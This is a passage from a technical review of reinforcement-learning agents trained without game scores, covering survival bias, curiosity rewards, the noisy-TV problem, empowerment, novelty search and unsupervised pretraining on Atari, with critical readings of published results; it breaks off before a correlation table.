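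They therefore hid both lost lives and game overs from the agent. The game still restarted, but the learning algorithm treated all play as a single endless episode. They also blacked out the score on the screen, since the reward predictor could have read it. For the simulated robots, they removed the usual rule that an episode ends when the robot falls over, and instead penalized the robot for leaving the permitted range of positions.

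People could put the missing information back, because their instructions told them to treat any clip that showed the agent dying as definitely bad. In many runs, however, a program replaced the people and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so a death that lost no points within the clip did not affect its choice. In these synthetic-feedback runs, for every game except Pong, Christiano and colleagues replaced the end of each episode with a penalty that the agent had to learn about through the comparisons. They do not explain the exception, but in Pong the agent already loses a point when it misses the ball.

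The synthetic feedback thus included a penalty for dying as well as information about the score. Christiano and colleagues give neither the size of the penalty nor the result of a run without it, so its contribution is unknown. They also list ending episodes at lost lives among their standard Atari settings. This contradicts their decision to hide lost lives, unless the setting applied only to the agents trained on the true score. If so, those agents had an advantage beyond their better reward.

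With synthetic feedback, Christiano and colleagues' agents scored about 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough comparisons. In the later experiment by Brown and colleagues, the best agent with a survival reward scored 68.9 without any feedback. The algorithms and the amount of training differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, if Christiano and colleagues had left the end-of-episode signal in place, a good Breakout score would have been poor evidence that the agent had learned from preferences.

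In one variation, the reward predictor learned only from clips collected at the start of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence over and over. They behaved much as one would expect from agents rewarded for survival, although they had no such reward and no sign that a match could end.

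### The same problem in imitation learning

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward increases with D, so it gets more reward for behaving like the expert. One common reward formula is −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and another is log D, which is always negative. When episodes vary in length, the positive formula also rewards the agent for surviving, while the negative one rewards it for finishing early.

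*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates this effect in a world with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until a limit of ten steps, or enter the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in the task EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep moving, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode immediately. An algorithm that really imitates its expert should succeed at both.

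Freire and colleagues tested three published implementations of the same algorithm, GAIL, with 15 runs each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play on EarlyTerm−. The third did the opposite. On a task where long episodes are good, the first two would look like better imitators simply because they favour survival.

They also tested the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, in an implementation that did not hide the end of the episode. Some runs matched the expert and others were no better than random. Every clip of a given length earned the same total reward, so the comparisons gave the reward predictor no information and it kept its random initial values. The sign of those values then determined whether the agent learned to stay or leave.

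In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) ran what amounts to a no-reward control for GAIL. They fixed D at 0.5, which turns the two formulas into constant rewards of about +0.69 and −0.69, and tested the agents on five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent only has to reach a goal, and in DoorKey it has to fetch a key and unlock a door first. In the other three worlds, the agent can also end the episode by making a mistake, such as opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table shows the proportion of test runs in which the agent completed the task.

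| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, learned | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant +0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Positive or negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents trained with a constant negative reward solved Empty every time, without any information from the expert, so success on that task is not evidence of imitation. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one. Agents trained with the constant reward never solved it, because opening the blue door first ends the episode sooner. Agents trained with the learned negative reward succeeded in 83% of runs, so that reward must have contained some information about the expert.

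The failure of the learned positive reward shows how strongly such a reward can favour staying alive over finishing the task. Jena and colleagues consider an agent that copies the expert perfectly until just before the final step, then alternates forever between an expert action, which earns a reward R, and a useless one, which earns nothing. Finishing the task would earn one more reward of R, while stalling earns a discounted total of Rγ/(1 − γ²). Stalling therefore earns more whenever γ is above about 0.62, and almost 50 times as much at γ = 0.99. The reward they propose instead, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, so it also penalises actions that look unlike the expert's. It did best or joint best in all five worlds.

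A much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), found the same bias in ordinary benchmarks. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated robotics tasks. In five of the ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour, for example because an episode ends when the robot falls. On these tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives. The researchers then added an "absorbing state", which the agent enters when an episode ends and which has its own learned reward, so that ending no longer means a reward of zero from then on. The advantage of the positive reward disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from the incentive to survive rather than from imitating the expert.

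## Agents trained only by curiosity

Agents rewarded only for staying alive failed in Enduro and Seaquest because they could survive there by doing nothing. A curiosity reward should prevent this, because an agent soon learns to predict a still screen and then stops earning reward. In a large 2018 study, Burda and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to play from this reward without the score or the end-of-episode signal.

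### Calculating the reward

The agent's input xₜ is a stack of the last four screens, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Each training step goes as follows.

1. A network φ turns the input into an embedding φ(xₜ), a list of 512 numbers that describes it.
2. The agent picks an action aₜ, and a second network f, the forward model, uses the embedding and the action to predict the next embedding.
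3. The game moves on, φ embeds the new screens, and the agent receives the squared prediction error as its reward:

rₜ = ‖f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

PPO trains the policy to increase this reward, which is the forward model's prediction error, while the forward model trains on the same play to reduce that error. Repeating an experience therefore earns less reward over time, and the policy has to reach other situations that the model predicts poorly.

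The squared error is a special case of surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. If the model's predictions follow a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², the surprisal equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Dropping the constant makes no difference here, because without an end-of-episode signal it adds the same amount to every return.

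A reward that shrinks as the model learns is hard for a value function to estimate. Burda and colleagues divided the reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted sum of rewards, which kept its scale roughly steady. They also rescaled the inputs using statistics from 10,000 steps of random play. Finally, they ran 128 copies of the game in parallel, which made training much more stable.

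Dividing the curiosity reward doesn't change its sign, so the reward is never negative. If the study had kept the end-of-episode signal, this reward would also have encouraged agents to survive.

### Four ways to describe a screen

The choice of φ determines what counts as a surprise. If φ discards the ball in Breakout, the agent gets no reward for moving the ball somewhere new. But the agent can get rewards from details that don't matter if φ keeps every flicker. Burda and colleagues compared four versions of φ.

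The pixel version has no embedding, so the forward model predicts the whole image. With random features, φ is a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) whose random initial weights never change. With inverse-dynamics features, φ trains together with another network that predicts, from two successive embeddings, which action the agent took in between, so the features should describe whatever the agent can control. This version comes from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). The fourth version uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and approximately rebuilds the image from it.

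The study compares the four kinds of features on whether they are compact enough to predict, contain all the important information, and stay fixed during training.

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | no | yes | yes |
| Random | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Inverse dynamics | yes | maybe | no |
| Autoencoder | yes | yes | no |

In a first comparison on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., predicting pixels worked badly in every game, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. The 2017 paper had also found pixel prediction clearly worse than inverse-dynamics features. The autoencoder did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and was somewhat unstable, so only those two were tested on the full set of games.

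Random features worked surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues suggest that these games may be visually simpler than people assume, so even an untrained network preserves enough information about the screen. In Super Mario Bros., agents trained on one daytime level with either kind of feature learned faster on another daytime level, but only those with inverse-dynamics features also had an advantage on a level with night-time colours.

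### Results on 48 Atari games

The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The researchers used the score only to evaluate the agents.

With inverse-dynamics features, the curious agent collected more game reward than a random agent in 36 of 48 Atari games (75%). With random features, it did so in 70%. A caption in the appendix gives slightly lower figures for most of training, about 71% and 67%, so the results depend on when in training the agents are compared. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in only 55% of games.

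If curiosity had no effect on the score, the agent would beat random play in about 24 of the 48 games by chance, and would be very unlikely to do so in 36 or more. Training on the curiosity reward therefore raises the score in many games. But beating random play can be easy. In Freeway, random play scores almost nothing, so an agent that makes one crossing per game counts as a success.

Burda and colleagues also report that some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game's reward, and give Breakout as an example. They publish learning curves rather than a table of final scores, and they did not train matching agents on the game's reward except in a side experiment on five games with sparse rewards. How much of a reward-trained agent's gain curiosity achieves in each game is therefore unknown, and the number of games with comparable scores is unclear.

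In some games the curious agent did worse than random play, and in a few its score fell as training went on. The study gives Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples. It suggests that the score may have little to do with exploration, or that the agent may explore badly. Both games give some support to the first explanation. In Atlantis, stray shots score well, so an agent that finds something more surprising to do than firing will score below random play. In Ice Hockey, a goal against the agent may be just as surprising as a goal for it, and a curiosity reward does not distinguish the two.

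### Why curiosity earns points in Breakout

In Breakout, knocking out bricks scores points and also earns curiosity reward, because it leaves patterns the forward model has rarely seen. The OpenAI blog post *Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards* describes spikes in the reward when a new configuration of bricks appeared early in training and when the agent first cleared the level after several hours.

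A rough calculation gives the cost of losing the last ball, which brings back the familiar full wall. Suppose that a half-cleared wall yields a curiosity reward of 1 per step, that the opening yields 0.1, and that it takes 200 steps of play to get back to a half-cleared wall. With γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps the ball in play can expect a return of 100. After a reset, it can expect

0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99²⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 8.7 + 13.4 = 22.1

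Losing the last ball therefore leaves the agent about 78 worse off, although neither the reward nor the training procedure marks the end of the game.

Unlike the pressure from a survival reward, this pressure applies only to the last ball, because losing an earlier one leaves the bricks as they are. It also depends on the rest of the game being more surprising than the opening. Burda and colleagues describe death as "just another transition", which the agent avoids only if it leads somewhere boring. If the agent is stuck in a part of the game that it can predict perfectly, it loses no curiosity reward when the game resets, and may even gain some.

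### Long rallies in Pong and strikes in Bowling

In Pong, curiosity encourages an agent to keep the ball in play, but not to win. During training, the curious agents' games grew longer while their scores levelled off, which Burda and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were maximising the number of bounces. The agents rewarded for survival had behaved in much the same way. By contrast, an agent in *Dynamic Memory-based Curiosity* (2022) that was trained on both the score and inverse-dynamics curiosity won by an average of 20.1 points, close to the maximum of 21.

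To test how much of the agent's behaviour depended on the built-in opponent, which follows a fixed program, the researchers replaced it by having a single network control both paddles, choosing a pair of actions at each step. The score isn't informative when the agent plays against itself, so they measured episode length instead. Rallies grew longer until they reached a limit in the emulator, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the joystick. The agent can therefore learn to rally without a ready-made opponent. However, the experiment doesn't show that curiosity leads to competitive play, because the two paddles shared a network and a reward, which encouraged cooperation.

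OpenAI reports that in Bowling, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. The researchers think the agent was attracted to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. If they are right, the agent was still getting information about the score through the screen. Christiano and colleagues hid the score in their experiments, but here it was only left out of the reward and stayed visible. According to OpenAI's post, a change in the score can itself be rewarding if the agent finds it hard to predict.

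Bowling's share of the gain would probably be above 1, but the agents trained on the score are a weak comparison. Even DQN only narrowly beat the best simple baseline in this game. Reward clipping may be part of the reason, since it can make a strike worth no more than a single pin.

### The noisy television

A forward model can't learn to predict true randomness, so a curious agent can collect reward from it indefinitely. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two screens comes next, and their embeddings are a distance d apart. The best prediction is the midpoint, which is off by d/2 whichever screen appears. If the reward is the squared error, the agent receives d²/4 on every toss, however long the model trains.

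*Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested three ordinary prediction networks on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by a 1, but a 1 could be followed by any digit from 2 to 9. All three networks correctly predicted the 1 that follows a 0. When given a 1, they produced blurred mixtures of several digits, which would leave a large error whichever digit came next.

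The noisy-television problem is named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen showing static and never looks away. Burda and colleagues built a version of this experiment in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 only for reaching it. PPO never found the goal when trained on that reward alone, but with a curiosity reward as well, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

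The 2018 study reported no such trap in its games, but the same group found one in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents on the score plus a forward-model curiosity reward, with sticky actions switched on. In Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with 24 rooms on its first level, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary between them, it could not predict whether the emulator would carry out its next action or repeat the previous one, and the two outcomes led to entirely different screens. The agent finished with an average of 400 points, against 2,497 for PPO trained on the score alone. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall! and Private Eye.

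Sticky actions, which defeated the Brute, also add randomness that a curious agent can exploit, so curiosity results with and without sticky actions measure different things.

One remedy is to reward the improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train an additional network to estimate what the logarithm of the error would have been before the forward model's latest update, then subtract the logarithm of the current error. For a coin toss the two are equal on average, so the expected reward is zero. The method improved scores in noisy versions of Atari games, but the agents also received the game's reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would play without it. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

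### Montezuma's Revenge without the score

Random network distillation (RND) avoids the coin-toss problem by predicting a fixed function of the current screen instead of the future. A target network with fixed random weights embeds the screen, and a second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same embedding. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two embeddings. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so there is no randomness in what the predictor has to learn. The predictor's error is large mainly on screens unlike those it has trained on, so RND rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens.

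Montezuma's Revenge is a demanding test for the RND reward because the points lie hundreds of steps apart even for an expert, and a random agent picks up the first key only once in several hundred thousand steps. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on this reward alone, with five runs for the most successful setting. The agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21. In four of the five runs, the best return was 6,700 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human.

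The 6,700 points are a peak rather than an average, so they are not evidence that the agent reliably plays better than a person or the score-trained PPO agent. The agent scores because it needs keys to open doors to rooms it has not seen. Once it has picked up a key many times, doing so is no longer novel and nothing encourages it to continue, so its returns were not consistently high. An agent trained on the score still has a reason to pick up the key, because it is worth the same number of points every time. Most experiments in the paper used 1.97 billion frames of training, nearly ten times the standard amount.

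Agents trained with the end-of-episode signal restored explored less. The researchers explain this with the example of a human player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room. If a game over reduced all her future reward to zero, she might never take the risk. In reality, she only has to spend some time replaying the opening, which is boring. The signal that helps an agent in Breakout can therefore hinder it in a game where reaching new places is dangerous.

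Losing a life can even be rewarding in itself. In a recorded episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the RND reward spiked when the agent lost a life, as well as when it narrowly escaped an enemy. Agents trained on both RND and the score often ended up jumping back and forth over a moving skull after they had collected the points they knew how to get. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. For an agent trained on curiosity alone, the only penalty for dying is a return to the familiar opening, which in Montezuma's Revenge happens only after the last life.

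### A rerun on 18 games in 2025

Santana, Costa and Colombini (2025), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, include a table of scores, which the 2018 study lacks. They trained a new curious agent on 18 Atari games and compared it with their own rerun of the earlier method. The new agent's world model consists of small recurrent modules that compete to process each screen. Some modules represent the present state and others the expected next state. The reward is the squared difference between the expected and actual next states. PPO again trains the policy.

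The new agent beat the rerun on 16 of the 18 games. The table below shows seven of them, with DQN scores from Machado and colleagues and random scores from Bellemare and colleagues, except for the Atlantis random score, which Santana and colleagues cite.

| Game | Random | Rerun of the 2018 method | New curious agent | DQN, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 110 | 2,465 | 3,123 |
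| Atlantis | about 10,000 | 9,800 | 47,540 | 232,443 |
| Beam Rider | 435 | 348 | 988 | 4,552 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 1,621 | 6,128 | 2,839 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 33 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 488 | 80 | 510 | 16,473 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 88 | 402 | 1,431 |

With DQN as a proxy for an agent trained on the true reward, the new agent achieves about 77% of DQN's gain over random play in Asterix, but only 22% in Seaquest, 17% in Atlantis, 13% in Beam Rider, 10% in Freeway and almost nothing in Kung-Fu Master. The percentage is not meaningful in Centipede because DQN barely beats random play there. Simple baselines from 2013 that hold one action, in some cases with occasional random moves, score higher than the new agent in Centipede, Freeway, Kung-Fu Master and Seaquest.

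Santana and colleagues ended the episode at death in all their experiments, which gave their agents an advantage the original ones did not have. Since their reward can't be negative either, this encouraged the agents to survive, and Santana and colleagues attribute the high scores in Asterix and similar games to strategies for staying alive. They did not run a control that replaced the prediction error with a constant +1 per step, which would show how much the prediction error added.

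The rerun is poor evidence against the 2018 results. Its scores fall below random play in six of the seven games, whereas the original agents beat random play in most of theirs. Santana and colleagues report that the original way of normalising the screens usually made the policy collapse after 50 million steps, so some of the low scores may come from collapsed agents. They also do not say whether "death" means a lost life or the end of the game. If the test games stopped at the first lost life, both curious agents' scores would be too low for a fair comparison with random play over a full game.

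### Do game designers reward curiosity?

Burda and colleagues attribute the frequent link between curiosity and score to game design. Designers want people to keep playing, so they lead players through a series of new challenges and award points along the way. An agent that seeks novelty will therefore follow the path the designer laid out.

Super Mario Bros. best fits the explanation that curious agents score well because people design games to reward exploration. Progress means reaching areas the agent has not seen, and with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Montezuma's Revenge is similar, because progress means reaching new rooms. Bowling fits in a different way, because its designers marked success with a display that happens to be hard to predict. Pong doesn't fit well, because the agent found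 long rallies more rewarding than winning. The explanation also doesn't fit the dozen or so games in which the curious agent failed to beat random play, since people designed those too.

The study never tested the explanation directly, for example by keeping a game's screens and rules but awarding points for different events to see whether the curious agent's score fell. Other explanations remain possible. Many games give points at a steady rate to anyone who stays alive, so avoiding the familiar opening would raise the score even in a game with no sequence of new challenges. The study's robot tasks have no levels or designer's curriculum, yet a simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking from curiosity alone, and another agent learned to strike two balls with a paddle. Curiosity may instead favour having an effect on things, which most games happen to reward.

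The fit between an intrinsic reward and a task can be fragile. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a computer search over four kinds of intrinsic drive found a reward that helped PPO on the training tasks and on one new task. When the researchers added a reset action that was absent during the search, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than PPO with no intrinsic reward. In Atari, a reset normally comes only with losing, so an agent that could reset at will might behave quite differently.

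Burda and colleagues also suggested, more cautiously, that many popular test-beds might not need an external reward. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) cites their study for the stronger claim that in simpler environments like Atari, curiosity "can entirely obviate the need for extrinsic rewards". The study supports this at most for individual games such as Breakout, and even there it gives no result for a matching agent trained on the score. An agent can beat random play in three quarters of the games and still miss most of the available gain in nearly all of them. The new agent of 2025 missed most of the gain in five of the six games where the share can be calculated. *GameBoyWorlds* found curiosity insufficient for its own, more complex games, and uses it only to search for interesting stretches of play.

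## Agents trained for control, coverage or novelty

Besides using curiosity, researchers have trained agents without the score by rewarding them for controlling what happens on the screen, visiting as many different screens as possible, or behaving unlike earlier agents. Agents trained on several of these objectives beat random play in most games, but usually by only a small part of the possible improvement. Agents trained on one of the objectives did worse than random play.

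### Empowerment and mega-reward

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action affects what happens next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | S = s)

where s is the current state, A the action and S′ the next state. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the next state, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the action. If four moves lead to four different squares of a grid, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At a title screen that ignores the joystick it is 0.

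To use this as a reward, one trains a network q to predict the action a from the states before and after it, s and s′. The agent receives log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s), where π is its policy. The reward is high when q gives the action a much higher probability than the policy did. Belikov points out that an agent can satisfy such an objective by staying in a small area and switching between the many states it can reach there.

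One-step empowerment also misses delayed effects, such as a shot that takes a second to reach its target. Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Mega-Reward*, designed a reward that includes them. Their algorithm divides the screen into a 4 by 4 grid. One network guesses the last action from two successive screens, and the weight it gives to a cell c measures the agent's direct control over that cell, d(c). A second network predicts each cell from all the cells of the previous screen, with a weight w(c, c′) for how much the old cell c′ matters to the new cell c. The control value of a cell is then

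gₜ(c) = 0.99 Σ w(c, c′) gₜ₋₁(c′) + dₜ(c)

and the reward is the change in the sum of g over all 16 cells.

Suppose the paddle's cell in Breakout has a control value of 1, and the second network gives the paddle's cell a weight of 0.6 when it predicts where the ball goes next. If the other cells have a value of 0, the ball's cell gets a value of 0.99 × 0.6 ≈ 0.59, although no action moves the ball directly.

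The reward is the change in the agent's control, so an agent that only keeps the control it has earns nothing more. Before discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to the final amount of control minus the initial amount, however long the episode lasts. Unlike a survival reward, mega-reward therefore doesn't automatically favour long episodes. It can even favour short ones. In games that end with a few seconds of flashing screen, the agent learned to kill itself because the flashing counted as control over everything on the screen.

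### Does mega-reward reach human level?

Song and colleagues trained PPO for 80 million steps on mega-reward alone and on six other intrinsic rewards. Mega-reward did best in 13 of the 18 games. The table shows eight games, with the random and DQN scores from earlier sections.

| Game | Random | Curiosity | Empowerment | Mega-reward | DQN, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 1,003 | 1,536 | 2,520 | 3,123 |
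| Beam Rider | 435 | 864 | 944 | 1,363 | 4,552 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 145 | 201 | 225 | 35.1 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 3,262 | 1,572 | 2,001 | 2,839 |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −20.4 | −18.3 | −13.6 | – |
| Kung-Fu Master | 488 | 3,042 | 425 | 352 | 16,473 |
| Pong | about −21 | −8.2 | −7.2 | −3.3 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 422 | 612 | 645 | 1,431 |

They describe empowerment as a failure, yet it beat curiosity in 12 of the 18 games.

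Song and colleagues also compared mega-reward with PPO trained on the score, using the formula for the share of the gain reached without reward. Mega-reward was far ahead in eight games, close in two and behind in eight. Against professional human players, it was far ahead in seven games, close in two and behind in nine. It therefore won by a wide margin in some games and clearly lost in others, though Song and colleagues conclude that it "generally" reaches both benchmarks. With DQN as the reference, the share is 6.7 in Breakout, 0.79 in Asterix, 0.41 in Seaquest, 0.23 in Beam Rider and about zero in Kung-Fu Master.

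The choice of games may have raised the scores. Song and colleagues do not say how they chose the 18, although they released videos of play on 57. They report that the method fails when the agent can move the camera, as in Pitfall!, or when objects are very large or very small. Pitfall! is not among the 18. They also do not give the number of training runs. Each score is an average over the last 50 episodes, with no measure of spread.

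The human scores for 16 games come from the professional tester in the DQN work, and Song and colleagues measured those for the other two, Air Raid and Berzerk. Beating the human score can mean very little in some games. In Double Dunk, mega-reward's −13.6 gives a human-normalised score of 2.3, but an agent that doesn't play gets a higher game score of 0.

It is unclear whether the mega-reward agent saw the end-of-episode signal, because Song and colleagues say they set up the games as in both the DQN paper, which kept the signal, and the 2018 curiosity study, which removed it. They did not train an agent on a plain survival reward for comparison. Brown and colleagues' survival agent scored 5,584 in Beam Rider, four times mega-reward's score, though that was the best of three runs. Mega-reward did better than the survival agent in Breakout, Pong and Seaquest.

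The agent may also have received the score through the screen image. Song and colleagues say they masked the displayed score, but in their worked example from Pong, the agent gains control of it when the opponent misses the ball, which raises the reward. The two statements conflict unless the example comes from a separate run.

The scores in the curiosity column are also uncertain. In the rerun by Santana and colleagues, the same method scored 80 in Kung-Fu Master and 110 in Asterix, compared with 3,042 and 1,003 in the table. Song and colleagues gave every agent the map of control values as an extra input, which may explain part of the difference.

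One objection to judging these agents by score is that reversing the sign of a game's points would not change the behavior of an agent that ignores them, but would turn a score above random play into one below it. No objective that ignores the score can therefore do well in both versions of the game.

### Novelty search

Mega-reward and curiosity reward single steps, whereas novelty search scores a whole episode by how much it differs from earlier ones. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested novelty search on 12 Atari games with evolution strategies. In each generation, this method makes 5,000 copies of a network with small random changes to the weights and has each copy play an episode. It then moves the network's weights towards those of the copies that did best.

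Novelty search favours the largest average distance to the ten most similar episodes in an archive of past behaviour, whereas ordinary training favours the highest score. An episode's record is the 128 bytes of the console's memory at every step, and the distance between two episodes is the sum of the differences at each step. If one episode is shorter, its last state repeats until the lengths match.

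Agents trained on novelty alone scored lower than agents trained on the game score in nine games and higher in Q\*bert and Seaquest. Both scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The table compares four games, using the 2013 scores for random play.

| Game | Random | Novelty only | Score only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 435 | 806 | 872 | 0.85 |
| Freeway | 0 | 22.8 | 31.1 | 0.73 |
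| Seaquest | 108 | 1,045 | 960 | 1.1 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 1,762 | 9,885 | 0.18 |

The high shares need some caution. In Beam Rider, the agents trained on the score did poorly, and the share falls to 0.09 if DQN's 4,552 is the reference instead. In Freeway, novelty search scored almost the same as the 2013 baseline that holds the joystick forward 95% of the time.

In Seaquest, the agents trained on the score dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up for air. Surfacing means briefly giving up points, so small changes to the policy did not raise the score. The novelty agents learned to surface in all five runs. Conti and colleagues note that their distance measure favours long episodes, and running out of air ends a life, so part of this success may come from an indirect reward for survival. However, the agent trained only on a survival reward idled in Seaquest, whereas a novelty agent has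 to keep changing its behaviour.

These agents also had some access to the score. The algorithm returned the highest-scoring policy it found. Training lasted at most 300 generations, so this choice used at most log₂ 300 (about 8) bits of information. The console's memory also contains the score, so an unusual score counts as novel behaviour.

Two smaller studies compared selecting agents for novelty with selecting them for reward. *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights* (2019) described behaviour by the sequence of actions instead of the console's memory. In Assault and Space Invaders, two of its four games, agents selected for novelty survived significantly longer than agents selected for reward. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) used seven games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Selection by score beat ordinary novelty search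 in games without marked local optima, such as Breakout and Space Invaders, but a variant of novelty search that measures novelty in pixels got the highest Breakout score.

### Scores before and after a brief look at the reward

Some researchers let an agent practise for a long time without the score and then show it the score briefly. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) tests this approach on 57 games with a method called VISR. The paper's abstract claims human-level performance on 12 games, but only after the agent has seen rewards.

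During practice, VISR draws a random list of five numbers, w, which acts as an instruction to the policy. A second network turns each screen into five features, φ(s), and learns to point them in the same direction as the current w. The agent's reward is the product φ(s)·w, so it is higher on screens that reveal which instruction the agent is following. The agent also learns to predict the discounted sum of future features, ψ, for each action. The value of an action under any instruction is ψ·w.

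This makes it easy to add the score later. After 250 million steps of practice, the agent plays 100,000 steps with rewards, and a linear regression finds the five numbers in w that bring φ(s)·w closest to the observed rewards. The networks do not change, so the score affects the agent only through w.

Each result below is an average over three runs. DIAYN is an older method that also rewards an agent for acting in ways that reveal which instruction it was given. Here it uses 50 separate skills.

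| Method | Steps with the score | Median human-normalised score | Games above random | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival reward | 0 | 0.3% | 28 | 8 |
| DIAYN | 0 | −3.2% | 9 | 0 |
| VISR | 0 | 3.8% | 40 | 7 |
| VISR | 100,000 | 9.0% | 44 | 12 |
| DQN | 10 million | 8.6% | 48 | 7 |

Before receiving any reward, VISR beat random play in 40 of the 57 games, but in the median game it closed less than 4% of the gap between the random and human scores. Hansen and colleagues call this version "somewhat underwhelming". During this test, VISR switched to a new random instruction every 40 steps, so its score reflects a mixture of everything it had learned. *APS* (2021), which introduced a later method, attributes VISR's limits to inefficient exploration. DIAYN beat random play in only nine games, so training an agent to behave in varied ways without using the score does not necessarily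 produce good play.

The most useful comparison is with the survival reward tested by Hansen and colleagues, who gave agents a small constant reward at every step and kept the end-of-episode signal. These agents reached human level in eight games, one more than VISR did without the score. On the 47 games that Hansen and colleagues could compare with the 2018 study, curiosity reached human level in five or six, depending on the features, against eight for survival. The curious agents did much better in typical games, with median scores of 7% to 8% against 0.7%, even though they had no end-of-episode signal. A few human-level scores are therefore weak evidence for any particular objective, since staying alive can produce as many. Curiosity and VISR have an advantage in games where surviving is not enough to score, though they gain little in most of them.

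VISR did have the signal. As its second network improves, its reward becomes mostly positive, which also gives it an incentive to prolong the episode. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of learning distinct behaviours.

*Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) presents APT, a method that rewards coverage. APT estimates how spread out the agent's experience is from the distances between screens in a learned representation, and rewards the agent for reaching screens far from the others. The paper reports human-level performance on 12 games after the agent has also trained on the score. This result shows that practice without the score can prepare an agent to learn quickly, but it doesn't show how well the agent would have played without ever seeing the score.

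### Comparing objectives with the score and with human play

These studies all train a new agent for each objective. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) instead recorded agents playing and calculated how well each met several objectives, regardless of what it was trained for. They used seven agents: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, PPO trained on the score, and two curious agents, ICM (which uses inverse-dynamics features) and RND, each trained with and without the score. Each agent played 100 million frames of Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. All but the two ICM agents also played 12 million frames of a wood-chopping task in Minecraft, for a total of 26 agent-environment pairs.

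Matusch and colleagues shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness so that they could count the screens. They then calculated four quantities.

- Input entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of time the agent spent on screen i. An agent that only ever sees one screen has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among 1,000 screens has ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.
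- Information gain is how much the agent's experience reduces uncertainty about which screen follows each combination of screen and action. The calculation starts from the assumption that all successors are equally likely and counts each distinct transition once.
- Empowerment is the mutual information between action and next screen, given the current screen. It describes the actions the agent really took, without the maximum in Belikov's definition.
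- Human similarity is the number of distinct screens seen by both the agent and human players, divided by the number seen by either.

The correlations over all 26 pairs were as follows.

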